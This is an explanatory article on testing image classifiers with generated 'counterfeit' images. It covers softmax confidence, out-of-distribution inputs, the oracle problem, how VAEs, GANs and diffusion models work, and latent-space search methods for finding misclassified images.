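# Counterfeit Images as Tests of Image Classifiers

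## What is a counterfeit image, and what does it test?

A counterfeit image is a picture that a generative model makes to pass as a member of some class, such as handwritten 7s or photographs of dogs. A generative model is a program that learns from existing images and then makes new ones that resemble them. Software engineers use counterfeit images to test image classifiers, the programs that sort images into categories, hoping to find errors that ordinary tests miss. A classifier should recognise the counterfeits that show a class it has learned and reject those that show anything else.

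### From pixels to confidence

An image classifier takes in a picture as a grid of numbers and puts out one label from a fixed list. Nearly all current ones are neural networks, programs with a great many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes on labelled examples until the outputs mostly match the labels. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) sets out the stages. The main body of the network condenses the image into a list of features. A final layer turns the features into one raw score per class, and a function known as softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For K classes with scores z₁ to z_K, the formula is

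$$\text{confidence in class } i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

A classifier with the three classes cat, dog and horse might give an image the scores 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each by the total gives roughly 94%, 5% and 2% (they add up to 101% because of rounding). The label is "cat", with a confidence of 0.94.

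The 94% depends only on the gaps between the scores, so scores of −6, −9 and −10 would give the same percentages. An image with hardly any trace of a cat can therefore get the same confidence as a clear portrait, as long as dog and horse score even lower. So the arithmetic does not support reading 94% as the chance that the picture shows a cat. The exponential also magnifies small leads, so raising the top score from 4 to 6 pushes the confidence above 99%.

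Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute many cases of misplaced high confidence to this fast growth. They trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and it misclassified only 1.69% of MNIST's test images. Yet its average confidence was 92% on typeface letters, 86% on handwritten characters from another collection, and 91% on random noise. These confidences still tended to be lower than those for genuine digits, and a lot of later work on rejecting strange images builds on this difference. The figures are ten years old, and the network was tiny by present standards.

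Softmax divides 100% of the confidence among the listed classes, leaving none for the possibility that the picture shows something else. *Open Set Wireless Signal Classification* (2023) therefore describes it as unsuitable wherever unlisted classes can appear. With ten classes, the highest confidence is always at least 10%, and the class that has it becomes the label. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, contrast this with conventional software. A square-root function should raise an error when given a negative number, whereas an animal classifier given a picture of a car labels it as an animal.

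Bendale and Boult (2015) argue in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that adding an extra class for "anything else" is not enough, because nobody can train on every possible unknown object. A small experiment by Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, supports this. They trained a network on keyboards, porcupines and an extra class made up of cups and skyscrapers. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which have more in common with the classes the network was supposed to recognise.

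### What a held-out test set leaves untested

Developers normally test a classifier by splitting their labelled images at random, training on one part and measuring accuracy on the rest. Both parts come from the same source, so they follow the same distribution, with each kind of image about equally common in both. Accuracy on the held-out images is therefore a fair estimate of how the classifier will do on more images from that source, but much weaker evidence of how it will do on images from elsewhere.

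In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show why with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In their training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve the task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. All three do equally well on held-out images with the same layout, so we can't tell from the score which rule the network learned. It had learned the position rule. When the researchers broke the link between position and class, its accuracy fell to chance.

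Something similar happens with photographs. *Fast and Useful* (2026) reports on a classifier with a common network design, ResNet-50, trained on 500 real photographs of each of 100 classes. Tested on the same classes throughout, it scored 77.1% on held-out images and 66.1% on ImageNet-V2, a test set that other researchers collected later by much the same procedure as the original. It scored 30.8% on ImageNet-R, which holds paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and 21.1% on sketches. Five hundred images per class is a small training set, so these scores don't show what the best classifiers can achieve, but the held-out score alone would not have revealed such a large drop.

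Collecting more test sets of this kind takes a lot of labour, and developers would have to guess in advance which variations to look for. A generative model can supply new images in any quantity. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) argues for new images over slightly adjusted old ones because new images can vary in all the ways the training images naturally do, such as the pose of an animal or the slant of a digit. *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (2020) adds that generated images are likely to be realistic, because training pushes the model towards images that are probable given its data.

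A generator trained only on photographs is a poor source of sketches, but it can produce unusual combinations of familiar features. A tester can use it to search for these combinations, which appear rarely or never in a random held-out sample.

### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. The term covers two situations that call for opposite behaviour. In covariate shift, a known class appears in an unfamiliar form, as when a classifier of handwritten characters receives typed ones. In semantic shift, the image shows an unknown class. Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that receives an aeroplane.

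*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats unfamiliar classes and unfamiliar conditions as separate kinds of change, either of which can occur without the other. For example, a driving system may encounter a bicycle when "bicycle" is not among its classes, or familiar objects at night. Presumably both changes can also occur together, as with the bicycle at night.

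Most researchers want only unknown classes rejected. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on a rejection method, even counts known classes in a new form as in-distribution, on the grounds that the classifier should be able to handle them. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe rejecting only unknown classes as the mainstream view but allow exceptions. In medical imaging, for instance, users may want a system to diagnose only scans just like those in its training set. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) extends the exception to changes in appearance that add no new class but make it impossible to tell which class an image belongs to. There is no agreed line between such damage and a harmless blemish. So calling an image OOD does not settle what a classifier should do with it.

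### The answer the classifier ought to give

It is more useful to sort counterfeits by the answer the classifier should give. Suppose a classifier has learned the ten digits, and a tester shows it three generated images.

One image shows a 7 with an odd slant and a bar through the stem. Any reader would take it for a 7, so any other label from the classifier is an error. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid when a person can confidently assign it one of the classifier's labels. They distinguish validity from realism, since a digitally altered dog may look unreal and still be recognisable as a dog.

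Another image shows a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9, with a loop that is not clearly open or closed, so no single label is right. If the tester asked the generator for a 9 and the classifier outputs 4, the mismatch is not evidence of a fault. The best response would be a confidence of about 50% for each digit. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call an input truly ambiguous when an ideal expert would judge that more than one class has a real chance of being correct.

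That last condition matters because an image can split a classifier's confidence without being ambiguous to people. Weiss and colleagues inspected by eye the 300 of MNIST's 10,000 test images on which a classifier's confidence was most evenly spread, and found 18 that might be ambiguous. The rest included illegible scrawls but also ordinary digits. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) search for images for which a classifier gives two classes nearly equal confidence, because small changes to them can flip the label. Such an image may be a clear 4 that the classifier handles badly, which is a real finding, or a shape that people could not name either. Software cannot reliably separate the two, so the researchers have human annotators inspect the images that pass the automatic checks.

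The remaining image is a letter K. The classifier should reject it, but a standard classifier has no way to do so. If it outputs 4 with a confidence of 0.97, it has mistaken a non-digit for a digit rather than one digit for another, so more training at telling 4s from 9s won't necessarily fix the error.

The same division matters in practice, beyond the toy case. Weiss and colleagues describe a system that looks for a type of cancer in ultrasound images. If a scan shows an implant, which was rare in the training data, there is still a correct diagnosis, and the system could pass the scan to a human expert. If the scan contains too little information, the system should give a probability, and the patient can decide about further tests. If the picture is not an ultrasound scan, the system should make no prediction and raise an alert.

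### Knowing the right answer

All of this assumes that somebody knows what each image shows. Somebody has already decided this for photographs in a labelled collection, but not for newly generated images. This is a case of what software engineers call the oracle problem. An oracle, a term used in this sense since 1978, is any procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that decades of progress in generating test inputs automatically have not helped to supply the expected outputs. When there is no specification to check outputs against, a person has to judge them as a last resort.

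*Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* defines a failed test as one in which the classifier's predicted label differs from the true label. This is hard to check for generated images because developers have no function that returns the true label of any image. If they had one, they would not have needed to train a classifier. Paying people to label every generated image costs too much.

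Testers mostly get around this by assuming the label. They start from an image whose label they know, or instruct the generator to produce a given class, then make changes and assume the label still applies. This is usually safe for an adversarial example, which is a real image altered too slightly for people to notice. A generated image can drift much further. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the risk with three generated images that a digit classifier got "wrong". One is a recognisable 9, as intended. Another is a clear digit but not the intended one, and the third is not a digit. Only the recognisable 9 shows that the classifier mistook one digit for another, but a program that merely compares the output with the intended label would count three such errors.

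### Other uses of the word

"Counterfeit" has no settled meaning. Most work on testing refers to generated or synthetic test inputs, and wants them to resemble the training data. Maryam and colleagues, for example, value certain generators because their images are hard to tell from real ones. In *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) instead use the word for images that look nothing like the training images, but that the classifier assigns to a class with near-perfect confidence because the researchers trained the generator to obtain that response. Images that people accept as members of a class test recognition, while those that only the classifier accepts provide evidence about whether high confidence is a reliable sign of a familiar input.

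Testing a classifier with counterfeit images is also different from building a detector of AI-generated images. A detector has to determine where an image came from, while a classifier only has to identify what it shows. A digit classifier that outputs 7 for a generated 7 is correct, and flagging the image as artificial would not help its users. Yang and colleagues accordingly treat forgery recognition and image forensics as a separate task, which involves finding irregularities in the surface of an image whose subject may be ordinary. The two are easy to confuse because one widely used type of generator, the generative adversarial network, includes its own detector. This second network learns to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the detector classifies as real. The detector helps to make the counterfeits and is not the classifier being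 tested.

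## How does a model learn to make images that resemble a training set?

An MNIST digit is a grid of 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, or 784 numbers. Filling the grid at random almost always produces static, because legible digits take up a tiny part of the space of all possible grids. Researchers call that part the data manifold. Nobody can write a formula for it, so a generative model has to learn it from examples.

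A neural network called the generator produces the images. Its input is a list of random numbers called the latent vector. These numbers usually come from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An untrained generator turns every latent vector into static, and training adjusts it until its outputs resemble the training images. Variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks and diffusion models each train the generator differently.

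### Variational autoencoders

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns by compressing images and rebuilding them. One network, the encoder, turns a training image into a latent vector. Another, the decoder, turns the vector back into an image and serves as the generator.

For each position j in the vector, the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ instead of a single value. The program draws a random number εⱼ from the standard normal distribution and sets zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ. Because all the randomness comes from εⱼ, the program can still calculate how a small change in the mean or standard deviation would alter the rebuilt image, and adjust the encoder accordingly.

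For each training image x, training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - D_{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

Here q(z|x) is the distribution of latent vectors that the encoder assigns to x, and 𝔼 is the average over vectors drawn from it. The decoder gives p(x|z), the probability of getting the original image back from the vector z. p(z) is the standard normal distribution. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical.

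The log p(x|z) term is higher when the decoder rebuilds the image more accurately. If the decoder treats pixel errors as normally distributed with a fixed spread, maximising this term is the same as minimising the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. The KL term penalises the encoder for straying from the standard normal distribution. For one position in the vector, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is zero for a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and about 2.3 for a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

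Without the KL term, the encoder could give each training image its own small region, far from the others. The decoder would reconstruct the training images very well, but a randomly drawn vector would nearly always fall between the regions, where the decoder had not been trained. The KL term pulls the regions together around zero until they overlap. After training, a user can therefore create a new image without the encoder by drawing a vector from the standard normal distribution and decoding it.

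Kingma and Welling also show that 𝓛(x) never exceeds the logarithm of the probability that the whole model assigns to x, so training raises a lower bound on that probability. The method's weakness is that it produces blurry images, because when one latent vector must represent several slightly different images, the rebuilt image with the lowest squared error is their average.

### Generative adversarial networks

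A generative adversarial network (GAN) replaces the pixel-by-pixel comparison with a built-in detector, the discriminator. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) compares the generator to counterfeiters making fake currency and the discriminator to the police trying to detect it. Each side's progress forces the other to improve, ideally until nobody can tell the fakes from genuine notes.

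In mathematical form, the contest is a minimax game, in which one player tries to maximise a quantity and the other to minimise it:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{data}}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

D(x) is the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that image x is real. G(z) is the image that the generator makes from latent vector z. The averages are over real images drawn from p_data and latent vectors drawn from p_z. V reaches its highest possible value, 0, when the discriminator gives 1 to every real image and 0 to every generated one. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to raise V and updating the generator to lower it.

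It is possible to work out the best discriminator for any fixed generator. Let p_generator be the distribution of the generated images. A particular image x then contributes to V the amount

$$p_{data}(x)\log D(x) + p_{generator}(x)\log\left(1 - D(x)\right)$$

This is largest where its derivative with respect to D(x) is zero, which means that p_data(x)/D(x) = p_generator(x)/(1 − D(x)). Solving for D(x) gives

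$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{data}(x)}{p_{data}(x) + p_{generator}(x)}$$

Suppose the density at x, roughly how common images like x are, is 0.3 among real images and 0.1 among generated ones. The classifier's best output is then 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, because three out of four images like x would be real in an equal mixture of real and generated images. The generator makes too few images like x, and it can lower V by shifting some of its output toward them.

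When the two densities match everywhere, the best discriminator gives 0.5 for every image. The generator learns from the discriminator's slope, which shows how changes to the pixels would raise D. A constant output has zero slope, so the generator stops learning, which is the intended end of training. V is then −log 4, or about −1.39, which Goodfellow and colleagues prove is the lowest value a generator can reach against the best discriminator.

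The signal can also be too weak at the start, when the discriminator easily rejects the generator's crude images. Suppose the discriminator computes D by applying the logistic function to a raw score r, which gives a value between 0 and 1. The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to r has size D, so when D is 0.01, the slope's size is also 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest training the generator to maximise log D instead. The slope is then 1 − D, or 0.99, which is about a hundred times as large.

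The proof that the generator's density ends up matching that of the training data assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that is optimal at every training step. Real GANs meet neither condition and are notoriously hard to train.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models learn to repair images in many small steps, instead of learning through the contest used to train GANs. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues introduced this approach in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015). They borrowed from physics the process of slowly destroying the structure in data, and trained a model to restore it. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), Ho, Jain and Abbeel simplified the training and produced images that rivalled those of GANs.

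The destruction involves no learning. Over T steps (1,000 in the experiments of Ho and colleagues), the program adds a little random noise to an image x₀. It can also jump straight to any step t with the formula

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

where ε is noise from the standard normal distribution, one number per pixel value. The noise added at step t has variance βₜ, which rises from 0.0001 to 0.02, and ᾱₜ is the product of all the factors (1 − β) up to step t. At step 500, the original image has a weight of about 0.28 and the noise a weight of 0.96. By step 1,000 the image's weight is about 0.006, so hardly anything but noise is left.

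The network, written ε_θ, receives the noisy image and the step number and has to predict the noise. Its training objective, which should be as small as possible, is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\varepsilon}\left[\left\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\right\|^2\right]$$

This is the squared error of the prediction, averaged over random steps, training images and noise. The correct answer is always available because the program added the noise itself.

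To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise x_T and works backwards:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + s_t u$$

Each step removes a fraction of the predicted noise and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh noise u of a fixed size sₜ. Large features appear early and details late. Going from noise to picture in a single step would work badly with this network, because a very noisy image could have come from many originals, and the best single guess is close to their average.

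The simplified objective produced better images than a version with the weights that follow from probability theory, which is closer to the VAE's objective. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the model trained with the simplified objective had an FID of 3.17, compared with 13.51 for the other version. FID measures the distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones, so lower is better. Ho and colleagues attribute the gain to the simplified objective's greater emphasis on the noisier images, which are harder to repair.

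The starting noise is the latent vector, and in this original design it has as many numbers as the image. Later systems, including Stable Diffusion, first compress images with an encoder and run the whole process in the compressed space, which reduces the computation needed (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, 2026).

### Moving through the latent space

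The latent space is the set of all possible latent vectors. It is useful for testing because nearby vectors usually produce related images. Directly changing a few pixels in an image of a 7 adds specks, whereas slightly changing its latent vector may slant the digit or thicken its stroke. Testers search the latent space for images that a classifier gets wrong.

Goodfellow and colleagues moved in a straight line between two latent vectors, which turned a 1 gradually into a 5 and a 7 into a 1. A straight line through latent space can therefore pass through images between two classes. Ho and colleagues added noise to two photographs of real faces, mixed the results in varying proportions and let the model remove the noise. Pose, skin tone, hairstyle and expression changed gradually from one face to the other, but eyewear did not.

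How testers find a starting point depends on the type of model. A VAE's encoder can turn a real, labelled image into a latent vector, so the search can begin from an image already labelled as a 7. A basic GAN has no encoder, so testers draw a random vector and look at the image it produces. They can do the same with a diffusion model, but if it adds fresh noise at every step, as in the method of Ho and colleagues, they also have to record that noise. Otherwise the same starting vector can produce different images.

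### How a label or prompt supplies the expected answer

A generator that draws a random digit does not solve the oracle problem. Conditioning reduces the problem by giving the generator an extra input, such as a class label, along with the latent vector. Goodfellow and colleagues already suggested giving this input to both networks of a GAN. The discriminator can then reject a convincing 3 when the label is 7.

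In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) write a generator of this kind as g(z, y), where y is the requested label. They add an auxiliary classifier, separate from the classifier under test, and penalise the generator by −log c, where c is the auxiliary classifier's confidence in y. The penalty is about 0.1 when c is 0.9 and about 2.3 when c is 0.1.

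The requested label y is then the expected answer for the image g(z, y). Song and colleagues checked whether each image matched its requested label by having five online workers label it and taking the majority vote.

Stable Diffusion takes its instruction as a text prompt such as "a photo of a pizza". One component converts the prompt into numbers, which the denoising network receives as an extra input at every step. Raising a setting called the guidance scale makes the picture follow the prompt more closely but reduces variety. The network usually predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the scale multiplies the difference between the two predictions. Maryam and colleagues used a scale of 3.5 to make their starting images and 1.4 to alter them. Their VAEs took no instruction, so the expected answer for a VAE's image was the label of the real image it had encoded.

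### What resemblance does not guarantee

A generator can make realistic images and still leave out much of the training set. A GAN trained on handwritten digits may draw only 7s and still get past a discriminator that examines one image at a time, because each 7 looks real. Researchers call this mode collapse. Goodfellow and colleagues, who named it "the Helvetica scenario", warn that it can occur if the generator is updated too many times while the discriminator stays the same. All the generator's output then moves towards the images that the discriminator currently rates as most real.

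Diffusion models are less prone to mode collapse than the older GANs, but it still occurs in recent generators. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two recent generators that make an image in a single pass. In the training data, 95% of the faces belonged to people aged 55 to 100 and 5% to children aged 12 or under. One generator, the Drifting Model, almost entirely dropped the children, while the researchers' own model, W-Flow, kept them. A tester using the Drifting Model would find hardly any errors on children's faces, however many images it produced, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the classifier handles them well. This is a serious problem because rare kinds of image are the ones testers most need from a generator.

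A generator can copy its training images instead of making new ones. The copies match the training set perfectly, and the objectives of GANs and diffusion models don't rule out copying. If the classifier learned from the same images, the copies are useless as new tests and make its accuracy look higher than it is.

The original papers checked for copying only lightly. Goodfellow and colleagues displayed generated images beside their nearest neighbours in the training set, but this comparison can miss a copy that the generator has shifted or recoloured. Ho and colleagues found that their model encoded training images about as efficiently as held-out ones, with a gap of at most 0.03 bits per pixel value. The small gap is good evidence against wholesale memorisation, but it is an average over thousands of images, so the model could still have memorised a few.

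Even a generator that neither collapses nor copies can have the same gaps as its training data. If a training set has no photographs of pizza in a cardboard box, the classifier may never have learned to recognise one, and a generator trained on the same set is unlikely to draw one. The test then misses an error that customers would find quickly. Maryam and colleagues trained their generators on the classifier's training set to make the comparison between generators fair. Song and colleagues instead trained the classifier on only the training portion of their data and the generator on all of it, including the test images, because they reasoned that an attacker could collect many images. Their generator could therefore produce kinds of image that the classifier had not seen in training.

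Maryam and colleagues' diffusion model is a partial exception to their rule. They started from a ready-made Stable Diffusion model, which had already learned from a much larger collection of pictures, and only fine-tuned it on the classifier's data. Some of its advantage on complicated images may come from this earlier training rather than from the diffusion method itself.

ControlNet, an addition to diffusion models, lets a user give more precise instructions, such as an outline or a pose, but it must learn from images paired with such instructions. Weissl and colleagues point out that those pairs limit what it can generate, which is a drawback when testing for failures that nobody anticipated.

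### What the images cost

Maryam and colleagues measured the computing resources that all three families needed on a single Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card. Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Data | Generator | Numbers in latent vector | Training (minutes) | Time per image (milliseconds) |
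|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VAE | 400 | 6 | 0.27 |
| MNIST | GAN | 100 | 9 | 0.7 |
| MNIST | Diffusion | 16,384 | 405 | 960.68 |
| SVHN | VAE | 800 | 93 | 4.07 |
| SVHN | GAN | 100 | 86 | 1.75 |
| SVHN | Diffusion | 16,384 | 572 | 1,213.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 1,024 | 423 | 2.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 100 | 450 | 1.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 16,384 | 362 | 1,903.29 |
| ImageNet | VAE | 512 | 2,521 | 11.92 |
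| ImageNet | GAN | 128 | 21,600 | 20.68 |
| ImageNet | Diffusion | 16,384 | 30 | 1,945.77 |

The diffusion model's training times are not comparable with the others because they cover only the fine-tuning. The ImageNet time of 30 minutes, compared with 15 days for the GAN, is especially misleading because the researchers fine-tuned the diffusion model on just two classes, teddy bears and pizzas.

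The times per image are more informative. The diffusion model was about 3,500 times slower than the VAE on MNIST and 94 times slower than the GAN on ImageNet. The test search Maryam and colleagues ran could generate 25 images in each of 250 rounds, or 6,250 images from one starting point. At the ImageNet speeds, generating all of them would take the GAN about two minutes and the diffusion model almost three and a half hours, although most searches stopped earlier.

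Whether the slower diffusion model is worth using depends on the images. Maryam and colleagues made 100 starting images per task with each generator and counted how many the classifier labelled correctly. For teddy bears, the count was 14 for the VAE, 85 for the GAN and 87 for the diffusion model. There is little reason to use diffusion for the handwritten digits in MNIST, where the VAE and the GAN each scored 99 and the diffusion model only 87, perhaps because it had originally learned from colour pictures.

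These measurements date from 2024, and the comparison has changed with newer generators. Training from scratch still takes a lot of computing time. *Optimal Transport Flow Matching by Design* (2026) reports training times for flow models, which are related to diffusion models and learn to transform noise smoothly into images. Training took about 28 hours for CIFAR-10 and 260 hours for ImageNet, on the equivalent of one Nvidia A5000 card.

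Generation, however, now takes much less computation. Han and colleagues report that W-Flow produces images about 100 times faster than diffusion models of similar quality, because it runs the network once instead of hundreds of times. A speedup of that size would cut the diffusion model's 1.9 seconds to about 20 milliseconds, roughly the GAN's time on ImageNet. The generator in *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) uses less computation to make a complete image than Stable Diffusion's standard decoder uses just to convert a finished latent vector into pixels.

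Testing methods have only partly caught up. Weissl and colleagues' method, which uses a newer but still multi-step diffusion model for ImageNet, took 64 to 98 seconds on average to find one failure, depending on the classifier. Maryam and colleagues' method took 190 to 213 seconds in the same comparison. Search times varied widely, with standard deviations nearly as large as the averages and sometimes larger.

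## How are generated images searched for ones the classifier gets wrong?

The simplest method is to request many random images of known classes from a conditional generator, run the classifier on them, and keep and count those whose predicted label differs from the requested one. An accurate classifier gets very few wrong, so researchers have developed searches that steer the generator towards images it mislabels.

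### Random sampling

*Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* reports a trial with a conditional VAE. The classifier for MNIST digits was 99.15% accurate on held-out images, and finding 1,000 failures took 300,256 generated images, or about 3.3 failures per thousand. A second classifier, for the small pictures of clothing in Fashion-MNIST, was 92.71% accurate, and finding 1,000 failures took 12,128 generated images, or about 82 per thousand.

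If a classifier errs on a share p of the generator's images, finding each failure takes 1/p images on average. A generator that imitates the training data well mostly produces images that are easy to classify, so p is small. The MNIST classifier erred on 0.85% of held-out digits and on an even smaller share of the VAE's digits, perhaps because the VAE rarely produces the messiest handwriting. In *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, Speth, Jasper and colleagues found that random sampling produced failures 0.21% and 0.32% of the time for two MNIST classifiers, and 7.78% and 1.74% of the time for two classifiers of German traffic signs.

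Whether 300 images per failure is too many depends on the generator's speed. With the VAE, the whole run of 300,256 images took under six minutes. Maryam and colleagues' diffusion model took 0.96 seconds per image on MNIST, so generating that many would take it more than three days.

*Manifold-based Test Generation* also describes a guided search with the same VAE. The search moved a group of latent vectors towards points where the classifier was uncertain, with a penalty for moving far from the centre of the latent space. To measure uncertainty, the program ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and recorded how much the outputs varied. The search needed only 3,324 candidate images to find 1,000 MNIST failures, but the repeated runs increased the computing time to nearly 18 minutes. It also tended to produce odd images, and only 310 of its 1,000 failures passed a manual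 check, compared with 663 from random sampling. Random sampling therefore gave almost seven times as many usable failures per minute of computing.

That is a good reason to try random sampling first when the generator is fast, but it is weak evidence about slow generators or other scoring rules. The speed comparison also leaves out an advantage of starting the search from a correctly classified image. The tester gets a pair of related images, one classified correctly and one incorrectly, and can look at what changed between them.

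### A genetic algorithm in the latent space

Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) ran an early search of this kind in *SINVAD*. They encoded a real test image with a VAE, made a population of noisy copies of its latent vector, and improved the population with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates and recombines them. To show why the latent space matters, they ran a simpler search twice with the same target score, once on raw pixels and once on latent vectors. Both runs reached similar scores, but the pixel search produced static, while the latent search produced an image resembling a digit.

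To find failures, SINVAD scored each candidate by the distance between its latent vector and the original one, with lower scores being better. It gave an infinite score to any candidate that left the predicted class unchanged, so the algorithm could not tell candidates that almost caused a failure from those the classifier handled easily.

Maryam and colleagues use the classifier's confidences to fill this gap. Their score, called the fitness, is

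$$\text{fitness}(x) = \sigma_{\text{expected}}(x) - \max_{i \neq \text{expected}} \sigma_i(x)$$

where σᵢ(x) is the confidence that the classifier gives to class i for image x. Despite the name, lower is better. Suppose the expected class is 7, and the classifier gives 0.70 to 7 and 0.25 to its closest rival, 1. The fitness is 0.45. If a mutation changes the confidences to 0.48 for 7 and 0.50 for 1, the fitness is −0.02. A negative value means that some other class has overtaken the expected one, so the image counts as a failure.

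The algorithm runs as follows:

1. The program makes an image from a seed vector. If the classifier already gets this image wrong, the program discards the seed.
2. It makes 25 mutated copies of the seed with the formula z + εδ. Here z is the seed vector, ε is a list of random numbers from the standard normal distribution, and δ is the step size.
3. It turns the 25 vectors into images and computes their fitness. If the lowest value is negative, it returns that image and stops. Otherwise it keeps the ten vectors with the lowest values.
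4. If the best fitness is the same as in the previous round, it doubles δ. If not, it resets δ to its starting value.
5. It makes 15 new vectors to replace the ones it dropped. For each, it picks two of the ten survivors, cuts both at the same random position, and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other. This is crossover. It then mutates the result as in step 2.
6. It clamps the new vectors, which means that any number outside the range seen during the generator's training moves to the nearest end of that range. Then it returns to step 3, for up to 250 rounds.

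The ten survivors pass unchanged into the next round, so the best fitness never gets worse from one round to the next. If it stays level, the search is stuck, and larger mutations may help. Maryam and colleagues tried two starting values for δ, one ten-thousandth and one thousandth of the range of the latent values. For latent values between −4 and 4, δ would start at 0.0008 or 0.008. After ten rounds in a row without progress, it would be 1,024 times as large.

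Clamping is meant to stop these growing steps from producing nonsense, and Maryam and colleagues concluded from preliminary experiments that it was necessary. But it limits each number separately, so it would allow a vector in which every number is at the edge of its range, even though the generator would almost never have received such a combination in training.

With the larger starting step, the search found a failure from at least about 97% of seeds for every generator and task. The MNIST classifier was 99.46% accurate, yet the search found a failure from all 99 of the VAE's usable seeds, after an average of 63 rounds. The search averaged only 27 rounds with the diffusion model.

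### Searching for the boundary between two classes

Mutation tries random directions. Another approach picks the class the classifier is most likely to confuse with the right one and moves towards it. Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, built a tool called Mimicry that does this with StyleGAN. This type of GAN converts the latent vector into a second code, with a separate part for each layer of the generator. The early parts mostly control shape, the middle ones texture and the last ones colour.

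Mimicry generates an image of the starting class and checks that the classifier gets it right. It then notes which class came second, generates an image of that class, and mixes the two codes:

$$w' = \kappa w_0 + (1-\kappa) w_g$$

Here w₀ is the code of the original image, w_g is the code of the target image, and κ is a weight between 0 and 1. Each layer has its own κ, so an image of a car might keep most of its shape while taking on the texture of a truck.

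An evolutionary algorithm adjusts the weights to minimise |c₁ − c₂| / (c₁ + c₂), where c₁ and c₂ are the classifier's confidences in the original and target classes. In the example of the 7 and the 1, this score falls from 0.47 to 0.02. A second objective favours weights unlike those already tried. The confidence score is lowest when the two confidences are equal and rises again when confidence in the target class is higher, so Mimicry looks for images on the boundary between the two classes. The classifier's label for these images may be narrowly wrong or right.

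Weißl and colleagues allowed 15,000 classifier predictions for each boundary image. With that limit, Mimicry took about 80 seconds on small images and almost seven minutes on ImageNet. SINVAD finished in under eight seconds, partly because it often stopped early. But in 59% of its ImageNet results, the starting class was no longer among the classifier's top two, compared with 7% for Mimicry. Such an image may still expose an error, but it gives no information about the boundary the tester wanted to examine.

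Merabishvili and colleagues replaced Mimicry's evolutionary algorithm with a binary search over a single weight λ, the share of the rival's code in the mixture. The search looks for the smallest λ that changes the prediction. Suppose the label flips at λ = 0.5. The program tries 0.25, and if the label doesn't flip there, it tries 0.375. Each test halves the remaining interval, so ten tests locate the smallest λ to within about 0.001. The program also rejects mixtures that differ too much from the original image on two measures of similarity.

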